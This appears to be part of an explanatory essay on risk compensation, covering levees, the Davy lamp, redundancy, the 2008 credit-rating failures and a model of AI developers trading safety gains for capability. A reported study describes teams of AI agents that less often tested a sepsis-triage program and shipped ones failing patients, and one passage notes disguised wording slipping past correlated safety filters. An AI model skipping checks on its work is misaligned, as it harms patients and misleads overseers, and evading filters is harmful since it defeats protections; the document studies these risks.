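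Ding, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains*, studied thousands of American levees using about 70 years of land-use records. On average, urban growth on protected floodplains sped up after a levee was built, and it sped up more than growth in the surrounding county. In some counties, growth slowed instead. The effect was stronger in central and western states, and the team thinks laws and regulations may gradually have reversed it.

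A rival explanation is that governments build levees where growth is already coming. Comparing a floodplain with its own county removes growth that the whole county shares, but not growth that was already coming to the particular stretch of riverbank engineers chose. Checking whether the growth or the levee came first doesn't settle the matter either. White's team found that developers put up buildings after the government announced new works but before construction began. Those buildings were a response to the levee, but in the records they look like growth that came before it.

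*New Insights Into Global Flood Hazard and Risk Considering Levees* (Zhao, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2026) found that urban areas behind levees worldwide had grown much faster than unprotected ones over four decades. In the paper's river model, population growth largely cancelled the protection, so floods affect about as many people behind levees today as they did in earlier decades without levees. Some of that growth would have happened anyway, so the result does not show what fraction of the protection was lost to growth caused by the levees.

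Levees can also raise the risk for some people even if nobody changes what they build. UC Davis' *Behind the Levee* describes a study, led by Nicholas Pinter, of the Sny Island levee district on the Mississippi. The levees there prevent about $51 million of damage a year, mostly to farming. Yet up to a third of the homes behind them face a higher risk of flood damage than they would with no levee, because a breach is so destructive. Someone who looked only at losses before and after a levee was built could mistake this effect for risk compensation.

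### The Davy lamp

Humphry Davy invented his lamp in 1815 for coal mines containing firedamp, an explosive gas that is mostly methane. A fine metal gauze around the flame lets air in but keeps the flame from igniting the gas outside. According to Grace's Guide's *Davy Lamp*, the lamp allowed miners to work deep seams. If mine owners used it to open seams they would otherwise have left alone, they used some of the added safety to produce more coal, much as a developer can use the safety added by a filter to release a model earlier.

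Pollution Solutions Online's *Flammable gas detection in coal mines* reports that the accident rate among coal miners kept rising despite the safety lamps, but it also gives reasons unrelated to deeper mining. A fast current of gas could make the lamp set off an explosion, the gauze was easily damaged, and some miners took it off, sometimes to light their pipes. *English Mine Explosions*, an old report in Scientific American, adds that the gauze in some lamps turned red hot.

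The claim that the Davy lamp caused more deaths than it prevented is plausible but unproven. Explosions were already increasing before the lamp existed. The Pitt Rivers Museum dates the increase to the late eighteenth century and attributes it to deeper seams, so mine owners were digging deeper before they had the lamp. A historian can't estimate an offset fraction from a rising accident rate alone. That would require explosion deaths per miner in similar pits with and without the lamp, and some idea of which seams nobody would have worked without it.

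### How backups can make a system less safe

Engineers often make a system safer by adding backups. If a car has two independent brake circuits, and each has a 1 in 10 chance of failing, both fail only 1 time in 100. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this reasoning can be badly wrong. The United States was rushing to add guards at its nuclear sites after the September 11 attacks, and Sagan warned that the extra guards could make the sites less secure.

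Backups may not fail independently. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reproduces Sagan's example of an imaginary jet on which 40 percent of engine failures are violent enough to destroy the other engines too. If each engine has a 10 percent chance of failing on a flight, a plane with one engine crashes 10 percent of the time. With two engines the figure falls to 8.2 percent, because the plane can survive an ordinary failure of one engine. With three it rises to 11.5 percent, because there is one more engine that might explode. A guard who secretly works for the attackers can likewise defeat the other guards. Failures can also be linked across a whole industry, as when many banks relied on the same credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

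Unlike backup engines, people know that they have backups, and may do less as a result. Sagan called this social shirking. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, gives the example of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed apparently because someone had installed switches upside down, even though more than 100 people had reviewed the spacecraft. Norman suspects that the mistake got through partly because there were so many reviewers, though one crash can't show that fewer reviewers would have caught it.

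Sagan's remaining concern, overcompensation, is risk compensation by organisations, which use added safety to produce more. His main case is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in January 1986 after both sealing rings in a booster rocket joint failed during a launch in unusually cold weather. The second ring was a backup for the first. The night before the launch, engineers at Thiokol, which made the booster, worried that the cold would slow the first ring. Four senior Thiokol managers initially supported a delay, but changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them about the second ring.

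The official inquiry emphasised pressure to launch, while the sociologist Diane Vaughan blamed rules and an engineering culture that had gradually made risky operations seem acceptable. The managers' later statements support Sagan's account well. One manager recalled reasoning that the second ring would seal if the first did not. This account doesn't rule out the other explanations, because people under pressure have more reason to trust a backup. The case also involves false reassurance, because the managers thought they had a working backup that night when they did not.

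How strong these effects usually are is much less clear. To illustrate shirking, Sagan assumed that a lone guard is 75 percent effective and that each extra guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that there was no public data on the real figures, and that small changes in the assumptions reverse the conclusion. If an attack succeeds only when every guard fails, the chance of stopping it is as follows:

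| Number of guards | Each extra guard takes 15 points off everyone | Each extra guard multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 | Each extra guard multiplies it by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Six guards are useless under Sagan's assumption but much better than one under either of Bunn's assumptions. Bunn added that guards might even become more effective in larger groups, because some guards at American nuclear plants said they would probably run from an attack they had no hope of defeating. He proposed using mock attacks to find out.

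Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, also thought that Sagan had overemphasised the dangers. Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, built a computer simulation of Sagan's argument. In it, infiltrators among the guards made security worse, and shirking added to the damage. Overcompensation alone did not make the system backfire, but it left less margin when an infiltrator got in. The simulation can show how these mechanisms interact, but not how strong they are in real organisations.

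### Teams of AI agents

Shirking is easier to measure in AI agents, because researchers can run the same team dozens of times. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running the same Anthropic model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents were told to catch at least 95 percent of cases and to keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to decide which mattered more.

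The teams' programs caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agent's programs did. The gap was 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, about 35 points with two of the others, and 5 points or less with the remaining two. The second task was a news recommender that had to attract views without spreading misinformation. On this task Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A company therefore can't assume a model will behave well in a team because it behaves well alone or behaved well in a team on a different task.

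The researchers had a model read the transcripts to find out what went wrong. Teams were less likely to test the finished program, so they less often saw that it was failing patients. When they did see it, they were less likely to try to fix it. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task, but only 4 points higher once the analysis accounted for these three behaviours. On the recommender task, the behaviours explained just 16 percent of the gap, and that could have been chance. The researchers did not control who tested the program, so the sepsis result suggests but does not prove that less checking caused the harm.

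The problem was that nobody had the job of checking the whole program. The manager had given each programmer one part, and an agent that sticks to its assigned part is usually doing what its user wants, so this isn't quite the shirking that Sagan described.

Srinivasan and colleagues tried separate reviewers, programmers reviewing one another, and review by the manager. None of these consistently closed the gap, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems across the whole system. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety didn't work reliably either, and a group chat helped only some models.

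The best remedy was to name one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, and to have the manager write a safety specification for everyone. This raised the teams' scores on the sepsis task by 32 points, to the single agent's level, and closed about two-thirds of the gap on the recommender task. A safety lead without the specification was nearly as good on the sepsis task but barely helped on the recommender. A similar remedy, an independent ethics lead, also worked when teams running an older model wrote consulting proposals. All the models were Anthropic's, so teams built on other companies' models may respond differently.

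### What studies of individuals miss

Studies of drivers and cyclists mostly measure how carefully people do something, while an organisation can change how much of it happens and where. For example, a town could be in far more danger after a levee is built, even if none of the homeowners behind it become careless, because there are now more of them.

Organisations' responses can also be hard to undo. A driver who learns that their brakes are worse than they thought can slow down the same day, but a city can't easily move off a floodplain. This can also affect where governments build protection. *Time Consistent Infrastructure Investments*, a simulation of American flood control after 1936, treats that choice as something to be explained. A government may say that it won't protect new building on a floodplain, but will be tempted to change its mind once thousands of people live there. Developers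 who expect this can build first and wait for the levee.

The people who gain from the response may not be the ones who bear the risk. Pinter considers the levee at Natomas, near Sacramento, a mistake because it opened largely empty floodplain to building. Developers and the local tax base benefited, while residents, the state and federal taxpayers took on the remaining risk. He thinks a levee makes sense for downtown Sacramento, which was already built up.

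Levees also push water onto neighbouring land. *Private Benefits from Public Investment in Climate Adaptation and Resilience* (Bradt and Aldy, 2023) studied house prices around levees that the Army Corps had built since 1990. It estimated that protected homes gained $862 million in value, while nearby unprotected homes lost $631 million because of the added flood risk. In 30 percent of the projects examined, some of that risk fell on a county that did not get the levee. The local officials who help pay for a levee therefore have good reason to overestimate its net benefit.

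## Risk models and credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks had an incentive to overestimate how well protected they were, because regulators let them borrow more when their assets looked safer. Banks judged safety partly by value-at-risk, which they calculated themselves, and partly by credit ratings from outside agencies. When American house prices fell, many of the ratings proved badly wrong.

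Value-at-risk is a loss that a bank expects to exceed only rarely. If a trading desk has a one-day 99 percent value-at-risk of $10 million, its model predicts a loss of more than $10 million on about one trading day in 100. The figure does not measure how large those losses could be, so a desk that loses $11 million on its worst days can have the same value-at-risk as one that loses $500 million.

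Suppose a bank caps a desk's value-at-risk at $10 million, and the desk reaches the cap by holding $400 million of bonds. Markets then become calmer and the bonds' daily price swings halve, so the desk's estimated value-at-risk falls to $5 million. The desk can now buy another $400 million of bonds without exceeding the cap, but if the old price swings return, a bad day will cost twice as much as before. The cap is a fixed risk tolerance, which an AI developer might also have. From the late 1990s, international rules let large banks use their own value-at-risk models to calculate how much money to keep against trading losses. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crisis, concluded that too often "risk management became risk justification."

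### How risky mortgages became AAA securities

Rating agencies such as Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch grade debts by how likely they are to be repaid. The best grade is AAA (Moody's Aaa). BBB (Moody's Baa) is the lowest grade that still counts as a sound investment, and anything below it is "junk". Fitch estimates that about 0.02 percent of AAA corporate bonds default each year.

Few companies earn an AAA rating, but bankers made AAA securities out of much riskier loans. In securitisation, a bank puts thousands of mortgages into a separate legal entity, which sells investors claims on the borrowers' payments, usually divided into ranked classes called tranches. The junior tranche takes the first losses, and the senior tranche loses money only after the tranches below it have nothing left.

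Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009), in *The Economics of Structured Finance*, explain the effect with two bonds that each pay $1 but have a 10 percent chance of defaulting and paying nothing. A bank pools them and sells two $1 claims on the pool. The junior claim fails if either bond defaults, and the senior claim fails only if both do. If the defaults are independent, the senior claim has a 1 percent chance of failing (0.1 × 0.1). If the bonds always default together, that chance is 10 percent, the same as for a single bond.

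Most cases lie in between. If each bond defaults with probability *p* and the correlation between defaults is *r*, both default with probability *p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*):

| Correlation between defaults | Risk of the senior claim | Risk of the junior claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 19% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 17.2% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 14.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |

The two risks always add up to 20 percent, because pooling only moves risk from the senior claim to the junior one. The amount depends on the correlation, which the agencies had to estimate. They had little practice at this because they had always rated companies one at a time.

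The lower tranches were hard to sell, so banks pooled those from many mortgage securities and divided the pool into new tranches, creating a collateralised debt obligation (CDO). In a typical example from the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's preliminary staff report, *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis* (2010), 76 percent of a CDO made from BBB tranches was rated AAA.

Repackaging made small errors in estimated default risk much more serious. Coval and colleagues simulated 40 pools of 100 bonds, in which each bond had a 5 percent chance of defaulting within five years. They then built a CDO from the pools' middle tranches, and the CDO's middle tranche earned an AAA rating. When they raised the bonds' default risk to 10 percent, that tranche lost half its expected value, while the senior tranches of the original pools lost only about 0.01 percent.

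The real securities were all vulnerable to a fall in American house prices. One Moody's model simulated 1,250 economic scenarios, but house prices in them rose by about 4 percent a year on average. Fitch told an investment firm in March 2007 that its own model would break down completely if prices fell by 1 or 2 percent for an extended period. By early 2009, house prices had fallen 31 percent nationally.

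### How a rating let banks borrow more

A bank's capital is roughly its owners' money, which absorbs losses before the bank's lenders lose anything. Rules at the time generally required American banks to have capital equal to at least 8 percent of their assets, after multiplying each asset by a risk weight. In 2001, regulators announced a rule that tied the weights for securitised assets to their credit ratings (OCC, *Agencies Adopt Recourse, Direct Credit Substitutes and Residual Interests Final Rule*).

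| What the bank holds | Risk weight | Capital needed for $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Securities rated AAA or AA | 20% | $1.6 million |
| Ordinary first mortgages on homes | 50% | $4 million |
| Securities rated BBB | 100% | $8 million |
| Securities rated BB | 200% | $16 million |

A bank with $4 million of capital could therefore hold $100 million of ordinary mortgages or $250 million of AAA mortgage securities. American banks also had to meet a separate borrowing limit that did not depend on risk weights, so they could not always hold the full extra amount. Big investment banks and most European banks did not face that limit.

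The lower requirement made sense if the ratings were right, because the holders of the junior tranches would take the first losses. If the ratings were wrong, the bank had more of a risky asset and less capital to absorb its losses.

Ratings allowed some investors to borrow and also determined who could buy the securities. Money market funds, which hold savings that people expect to withdraw at any time, could buy only highly rated debt. Since 1989, American pension funds had been allowed to buy mortgage securities rated A or better.

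### How the ratings performed

Moody's gave its top rating to 42,625 tranches of mortgage securities between 2000 and 2007. The commission's staff followed those issued in 2006, along with CDOs from the same year:

| Issued in 2006 | Later downgraded by Moody's | Failed to repay some principal |
|---|---|---|
| Mortgage securities rated Aaa | About 80% | Just under 10% |
| Mortgage securities rated Baa | Over 90% | Over 80% |
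| CDO tranches rated Aaa | Over 90% | Over 80% |
| CDO tranches rated Baa | Over 90% | Over 90% |

The Aaa CDO tranches failed about as often as Baa mortgage securities, which many of them contained. But most of the Aaa mortgage securities had kept up their principal payments even though Moody's had downgraded them.

Ospina and Uhlig (2018), in *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008*, used this difference to challenge the usual story about ratings. They found that AAA mortgage securities issued without government backing had lost only 2.3 percent on average by 2013. Those backed by subprime mortgages (loans to people with poor credit) had lost 0.42 percent, according to a passage quoted in *The AAA tranche of subprime science, revisited* (2018). Ospina and Uhlig judged the misrating of AAA securities to be modest.

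These figures show that AAA mortgage securities did not become worthless, but they don't cover the CDOs made from those securities. Even 2.3 percent is a large loss for an asset that was supposed to be almost riskless. Moody's benchmark for an Aaa bond was an expected loss below 0.0016 percent over five years, or $16 on a $1 million bond. A 2.3 percent loss also exceeds the 1.6 percent capital requirement.

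Small losses are dangerous for a firm with little capital. The commission found that, by one measure, some big investment banks held $40 of assets for every dollar of capital, so a fall of less than 3 percent could wipe them out. Many of them borrowed overnight and needed lenders to renew the loans every day. A security that would eventually repay nearly everything could still ruin its owner if its price fell sharply first. Downgrades made this worse because many contracts required a firm to hand over cash or other assets when its own rating or the rating of something it had insured fell. According to Insurance Journal (2011), a Senate panel called the mass downgrades the "immediate trigger" for the crisis.

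### Why the ratings were wrong

In *Testimony of Raymond W. McDaniel*, Moody's chief executive blamed an unprecedented and unanticipated economic downturn. This is partly true, because subprime lending on such a scale was new and the agencies had little data on how the loans would perform in a slump. But in October 2006 a separate Moody's subsidiary predicted that national house prices would probably fall the next year, and Moody's continued to give many mortgage securities its top rating.

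Lenders also changed their behaviour in response to the models. A lender that keeps a mortgage has reason to find out whether the borrower's job is secure, but one that plans to sell it gains more by concentrating on what investors see, such as the credit score. If lenders stop asking about jobs, borrowers with a given score become riskier, and a model based on earlier loans will predict too few defaults. Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015), in *The failure of models that predict failure*, found this pattern in subprime mortgages issued between 1997 and 2006. As lenders sold more of their loans, a model based on loans from the early years increasingly underestimated defaults among borrowers for whom the information not reported to investors mattered most.

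This was probably only part of the problem. Default models have also failed in periods when lenders sold hardly any mortgages to private investors.

The agencies did not always follow their own models either. *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2009) compared the ratings of 916 CDOs with the output of one major agency's model. On average, the AAA share of a CDO was 12.1 percentage points larger than the model implied. The gap was largest among the fifth of CDOs with the lowest model results, where the model supported an AAA share of 42.6 percent but the actual share was 69.4 percent. There was almost no gap among the fifth with the highest model results.

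Griffin and Tang found that the increases were not explained by factors that could justify overruling the model, such as an experienced manager or extra insurance. CDOs with larger increases also later had more downgrades. They estimated that the AAA tranches would have averaged BBB if the agency had followed its model and its own default standards. At that rating, American capital rules would have required a bank holding $100 million of these tranches to have $8 million of capital instead of $1.6 million.

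An obvious explanation for the inflated ratings is that banks paid the agencies to rate their securities. The agencies had switched from charging investors to charging issuers in the 1970s, and a bank that disliked one agency's assessment could go to another. American regulators found an internal message in which an analyst complained that her firm would rate a deal even if cows had structured it. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* found that agencies raised ratings above their models' results when a competitor was using more lenient assumptions. That looks more like an effort to keep customers than an honest mistake, though agencies could also have learned from each other's assumptions.

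Issuers also paid for ratings on ordinary corporate bonds, and those ratings held up much better, so the payment system can't be the whole explanation. It probably did more damage with CDOs because they were harder to assess and there was little history to check a generous rating against. It helps explain why the agencies gave inaccurate ratings, but not why so many sophisticated buyers accepted them.

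### How much of the crisis false reassurance explains

Some of those buyers may not have cared whether the ratings were right. If they expected the government to rescue them, moral hazard could have made them and their lenders careless. This explanation fits Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two huge mortgage companies whose debts investors expected the government to honour. The commission concluded that the two companies contributed to the crisis but were not a primary cause.

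Moral hazard is a less convincing explanation of what happened inside the big banks. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *The CDO Machine*, Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and the insurer AIG believed their own models and kept exposure to what they took to be the safest CDO tranches. Citigroup's chief executive told the commission that he would not have found it remarkable for the bank to hold $40 billion of mortgage securities with such high ratings. This testimony should be treated with some caution, because bankers have an interest in saying afterwards that they were fooled. But bankers who were knowingly gambling on a rescue would probably have monitored these holdings more closely.

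Douglas Holtz-Eakin sat on the commission and dissented from its conclusions. He recalled in a publication by the R Street Institute (2018) that he had at first expected firms like Goldman Sachs and J.P. Morgan to do their own checks, which would have made the ratings irrelevant. He changed his mind during the inquiry. His account is stronger evidence of false reassurance than the bankers' own accounts, because he had no losses to excuse.

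Other people did see the danger. Investors could insure mortgage securities against default, and one price index fell as that insurance became more expensive. By the end of February 2007, the index for BBB securities from late 2006 had fallen by more than 30 percent, nearly eight months before Moody's downgraded such securities in large numbers. Lenders also knew they were making loans that borrowers could not afford, and banks knowingly sold securities containing loans that had failed the banks' own checks.

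A rating could increase risk even when the buyer did not believe it. Suppose a fund may buy only AAA debt, and one AAA security pays slightly more than the others. The fund's manager may suspect that it pays more because it is riskier and buy it anyway, since the rating permits the purchase. Coval and colleagues think banks had a similar motive, because they had to hold so little capital against AAA securities. A different rule might have stopped these buyers where better information would not have.

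The commission's majority concluded that the crisis could not have happened without the rating agencies. That is plausible for the CDO market, which could hardly have grown so large without AAA ratings. But this doesn't make the agencies the main cause, since house prices would probably still have risen and fallen without them, and banks would still have depended on overnight loans. Hennessey (2011), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Keith Hennessey, Commissioner*, adds that features specific to American regulation cannot explain why financial firms also failed across Europe. This is a reason not to give the 2001 capital rule too much weight, though European banks also bought AAA securities and relied on the same agencies.

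False reassurance probably explains much of why large firms held so many CDOs with so little capital behind them. It explains less of the housing boom and the 2008 panic. Any percentage put on its contribution would be guesswork, partly because regulatory permission and mistaken belief in the CDOs' safety encouraged the same purchases.

### Numerical risk estimates and safety ratings for AI

AI researchers have begun to produce similar numbers. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), the non-profit SaferAI and its collaborators built nine models of how AI could help people carry out cyberattacks. They broke each attack into steps and asked experts how a system's test scores would affect factors such as the number of attackers and their chance of success. They then ran simulations to combine the answers into a range of possible harm. A range shows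 uncertainty that a single figure leaves out, and the separate steps let critics see which assumptions matter. A regulator that allowed the release of any system with estimated harm below a set number could lose both advantages, because developers would concentrate on getting below that number.

The correlation problem applies to AI safety filters in almost the same way. Suppose a developer has a filter that misses 10 percent of harmful requests and adds a second with the same miss rate. If the misses are independent, only 1 percent of harmful requests get past both, so the developer might offer the model to ten times as many people and expect no more harm than before. But if the same disguised wording gets past both filters, 10 percent of harmful requests still get through, and the larger release produces ten times the harm.

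Ratings of whole AI companies have so far carried less risk of false reassurance. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, has a panel of experts grade the leading developers in its *AI Safety Index*. No company scored above a C+ in the 2025 editions, so the grades gave little reassurance. The companies don't pay for the grades, and a good grade doesn't exempt them from any rule. An early version of SB 813, a California bill from 2025, would have given developers some protection from lawsuits if an approved private body had certified their models. That would have made certification more like an AAA rating, especially if developers could choose the certifier.

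*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four "assurance levels" that describe how thoroughly an auditor has checked a company. The levels address a weakness of credit ratings, which used the same AAA label for a company with a long record and for a CDO full of new kinds of loans. They would help only if readers understood that an auditor can check a company thoroughly and still find that its system is dangerous.

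The largest difference is that AI has no long record of losses. *A Little Knowledge Is A Dangerous Thing* (Luo, Tang and Wang, 2009) attributed part of the mispricing of CDOs to limited historical data, but rating agencies at least had decades of ordinary defaults to learn from. Being 95 percent confident that a yearly risk is below 0.02 percent, the rate for AAA corporate bonds, requires about 15,000 years of independent experience without a failure. An agency can get that by watching 1,500 unrelated bonds for ten years. There are only a few leading AI models, their developers replace them within months, and they share many methods and weaknesses.

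Investors in mortgage securities also had market prices, which signaled trouble months before the agencies acted, and they could not lose more than they had paid. Nobody trades a security whose price tracks the risk of an AI catastrophe, and the harm from one has no such limit. However, AI developers can run millions of harmful requests through a filter before releasing a model, while banks could not create a housing crash to test their CDOs. Risk estimates for common kinds of misuse can therefore rest on much better evidence than those for catastrophes.

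## How one developer may turn safety gains into capability

A trading desk with a cap on its value-at-risk buys more bonds when its model shows less risk, because the cap is what limits its purchases. An AI developer could behave similarly without a cap, by weighing what it hopes to gain against the chance of disaster. The economist Philip Trammell (2024), in *Notes on risk compensation*, works through this reasoning for a single developer with no competitors.

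### The developer's choice

In the model, people outside the company do an amount of safety work, *S*. The developer then chooses *C*, which stands for how capable its system is, how widely it deploys the system, or both. The system either causes an existential catastrophe straight away or turns out to be safe. The chance of survival is exp(−*C*/*S*). Survival is certain if *C* is zero. Otherwise, it becomes less likely as *C* rises and more likely as *S* rises.

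A catastrophe is worth zero to the developer. If all goes well, the developer gets *C* + *k*, where *k* is the value of life without the system. One unit of *C* is however much extra capability the developer values at one unit, so *C* is not a benchmark score, and nobody could look up today's value of *S* either. The developer wants to maximise

expected payoff = exp(−*C*/*S*) × (*C* + *k*)

A small increase in *C* raises the second factor at a proportional rate of 1/(*C* + *k*) and lowers the first at a proportional rate of 1/*S*. The developer keeps going until the two rates are equal, which happens when *C* + *k* = *S*. The best choice is therefore

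*C* = *S* − *k*

and the chance of survival is exp(−(*S* − *k*)/*S*), or exp(−(1 − *k*/*S*)). If *S* is smaller than *k*, the developer deploys nothing. With *k* = 1, the results are:

| Safety work (*S*) | Capability chosen (*C*) | Chance of survival | Developer's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 1.21 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.47 | 1.89 |
| 8 | 7 | 0.42 | 3.33 |
| 30 | 29 | 0.38 | 11.41 |

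At *S* = 1, the system is so dangerous that no amount of capability is worth the risk. At *S* = 2, the developer goes ahead and accepts a 39 percent chance of catastrophe, and at *S* = 4 it accepts 53 percent. Each increase in safety work makes catastrophe more likely but also raises the developer's expected payoff. The developer is making no mistake by its own standards, because the benefit it gets if it avoids catastrophe grows faster than its chance of avoiding catastrophe falls.

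The developer is cautious because it would lose *k*, the value of life without the system, if things went wrong. When *S* is low, the developer can't safely get much capability, so *k* is a large part of what is at stake. As *S* grows, the possible gains become much larger than *k*, and the developer acts more and more as if *k* were zero.

### The exact case of fixed risk tolerance

If *k* is zero, the developer considers life without the system as bad as a catastrophe, and its risk tolerance is exactly fixed. It sets *C* equal to *S*, so the chance of survival is exp(−1), or about 0.37, however much safety work anyone does.

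More generally, a developer has a fixed risk tolerance if it always chooses *C* to keep the probability of survival at the same value, *p*. In this model, *C* = *S* × ln(1/*p*), where ln is the natural logarithm. A developer that accepts a 1 percent risk sets *C* at about 0.01 × *S*, and one that accepts a 63 percent risk sets *C* equal to *S*. Both double their capability when *S* doubles. A written risk threshold therefore leads to the same response as a preference with *k* = 0, although any threshold a company wrote down would presumably be much stricter than 63 percent.

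The value of *k* determines whether the offset fraction is below, at or above 1. Suppose safety work doubles from *S* = 2 to *S* = 4:

| Value of life without the system (*k*) | Change in *C* | Survival before | Survival after, if *C* had stayed the same | Actual survival after | Offset fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (worse than catastrophe) | 3 to 5 | 0.22 | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.75 |
| 0 (as bad as catastrophe) | 2 to 4 | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 1 |
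| 1 (better than catastrophe) | 1 to 3 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.47 | 1.8 |

Safety work backfires only for the developer with the most reasonable view of life without AI. That developer was already being careful, so it can reduce its caution more.

A regulator could also impose a fixed risk tolerance. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed limiting the existential risk that each leading AI company may create, for example to 1 percent a month. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a similar cap, under which a company must slow down whenever its monthly risk would exceed the limit. In one illustrative scenario, the cap delays development by 12 months. The delay grows to 25 months if safety research is half as productive, and to 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. Under such a cap, better safety research therefore mostly speeds up development. Total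 risk may still fall, because the company runs the permitted risk for fewer months.

Gan contrasts this with rules that fix how a company divides its computing power between research and other uses. Those rules fix when the company reaches each level of capability, so more productive safety research lowers the risk.

### What happens when capability reaches a limit

So far the developer could always gain by choosing a higher *C*. In reality there is a limit at any given time to how much a company can build and sell, and to how much good more capability would do it. Suppose *C* cannot go above 3, and *k* is still 1:

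| Safety work (*S*) | Capability chosen (*C*) | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.47 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.69 |
| 30 | 3 | 0.90 |

Survival now follows a U shape. It falls while the developer turns its safety gains into capability, then rises slowly after *S* = 4, when the developer has reached the limit and can add no more capability. Survival gets back to 0.61 only at *S* = 6, and it never quite returns to 1, because the world now has a dangerous system that it did not have at *S* = 1.

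Trammell thinks aviation followed a similar path. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, almost nobody would fly, so there would be fewer crashes than there are now. Once planes were safe enough for ordinary passengers, further improvements made each flight much safer. Airlines had little to gain by flying more recklessly, since passengers would save only a few minutes and a little money.

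The same safety work can therefore help or harm, depending on how far the developer is keeping capability below the level it would choose if safety were no concern. Suppose *S* increases from 8 to 30. If the limit on *C* is 3, the developer is already at the limit, and survival rises from 0.69 to 0.90. If the limit is 29, the developer raises *C* from 7 to 29, and survival falls from 0.42 to 0.38.

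That gap can also change after the safety work is done. If *S* is 30 and new technology raises the limit from 3 to 29, the developer raises capability to 29 and survival falls from 0.90 to 0.38. A safety gain that seemed secure may have lasted only because nobody yet knew how to build anything more powerful.

A hard limit makes the switch look too sudden. The gains from more capability usually tail off gradually, so even a developer close to its limit would probably push capability slightly further if its system became safer. Similarly, Trammell argues that making planes 1 percent safer might make pilots slightly more careless, but not 1 percent more.

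### Cheaper capability or cheaper survival

We can also understand the result as a trade-off in which the developer has to give up some capability to get a better chance of survival, or the reverse. When safety work doubles *S*, the developer can have twice as much capability with the same chance of survival, and a small further increase in capability then lowers that chance by half as much as it would have before.

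Trammell compares this to a government that pays for better carrot farming. Carrots get cheaper and shoppers buy more of them, but they may buy more or fewer potatoes. Shoppers who find the two interchangeable switch to carrots, while those who like a fixed mix in their stew spend some of the savings on extra potatoes. In the model, a developer with *k* = 0 chooses the same level of survival as before, and one with *k* above zero treats the goods as closer substitutes and chooses less survival.

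Other safety work instead reduces how much capability the developer must give up for a given chance of survival. Suppose *S* = 2 and *k* = 1, so the developer deploys a system with *C* = 1 and the probability of survival is 0.61. A new safeguard then raises that probability to 0.90 for this system but does nothing for stronger ones. The developer's expected payoff from staying at *C* = 1 is now 1.80, while any stronger system would bring less than 1.21. The developer therefore stays at *C* = 1, and none of the gain in survival is lost. Trammell bases some of his practical advice on this difference between the two kinds of safety work.

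There is reason to expect much safety work to be of the less helpful kind. Survival is already certain at *C* = 0, so safety work can only improve it at higher levels of capability, and the improvement must grow with capability over at least some range. In that range, safety work increases the developer's incentive to go further. Near the limit on capability, the pattern can reverse because there is little more capability to gain.

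### Mistaken beliefs and slow responses

So far, the developer in the model knows exactly how dangerous its system is, so there is no false reassurance. Now suppose it always believes that people have done twice as much safety work as they really have. It then chooses *C* = 2*S* − *k*, and with *k* = 1 and *S* = 2 the chance of survival is 0.22 instead of 0.61. More safety work still lowers survival, but from a much lower starting level.

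The direction of the effect can change if the developer misjudges how much each improvement helps. With *k* = 0, a developer that judges this accurately keeps survival at 0.37. If a developer thinks that doubling *S* makes the system four times as safe, raising *S* from 1 to 4 cuts survival from 0.37 to 0.02. If it thinks that *S* must quadruple to make the system twice as safe, the same increase raises survival to 0.61, because the developer underrates its safeguards and converts only part of their benefit into capability.

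A safety measure that does nothing can lower survival more than one that works, if the developer believes it works. In the earlier example with *k* = 1 and *S* = 2, survival starts at 0.61. If a new measure really doubles *S*, the developer raises *C* from 1 to 3 and survival falls to 0.47. If the developer only thinks *S* has doubled, it still raises *C* to 3, and survival falls to 0.22. One commenter on the post argued that when a project has reduced risk by much less than everyone believes, people should publicise the gap. In this example, correcting the developer's mistake would return survival to 0.61.

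Compensation also depends on the order of events. If the developer settles on *C* before outsiders add safety work, it can't compensate, and all the extra work raises survival. Trammell suspects that many people picture this when they choose a career in safety. In practice, developers respond to what others have done, but only after a delay. If *S* rises from 2 to 4 and *C* stays at 1 for a while, survival during that time is 0.78. It drops to 0.47 only when the developer raises *C* in response.

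Delay therefore makes the world safer in the meantime, but it also hides the eventual harm. A researcher who publishes a safety method and doesn't see faster releases the next month has learned very little about its long-run effect. Road researchers have the same difficulty with drivers who adapt slowly, but it is worse here because each new model also differs from the last in many other ways.

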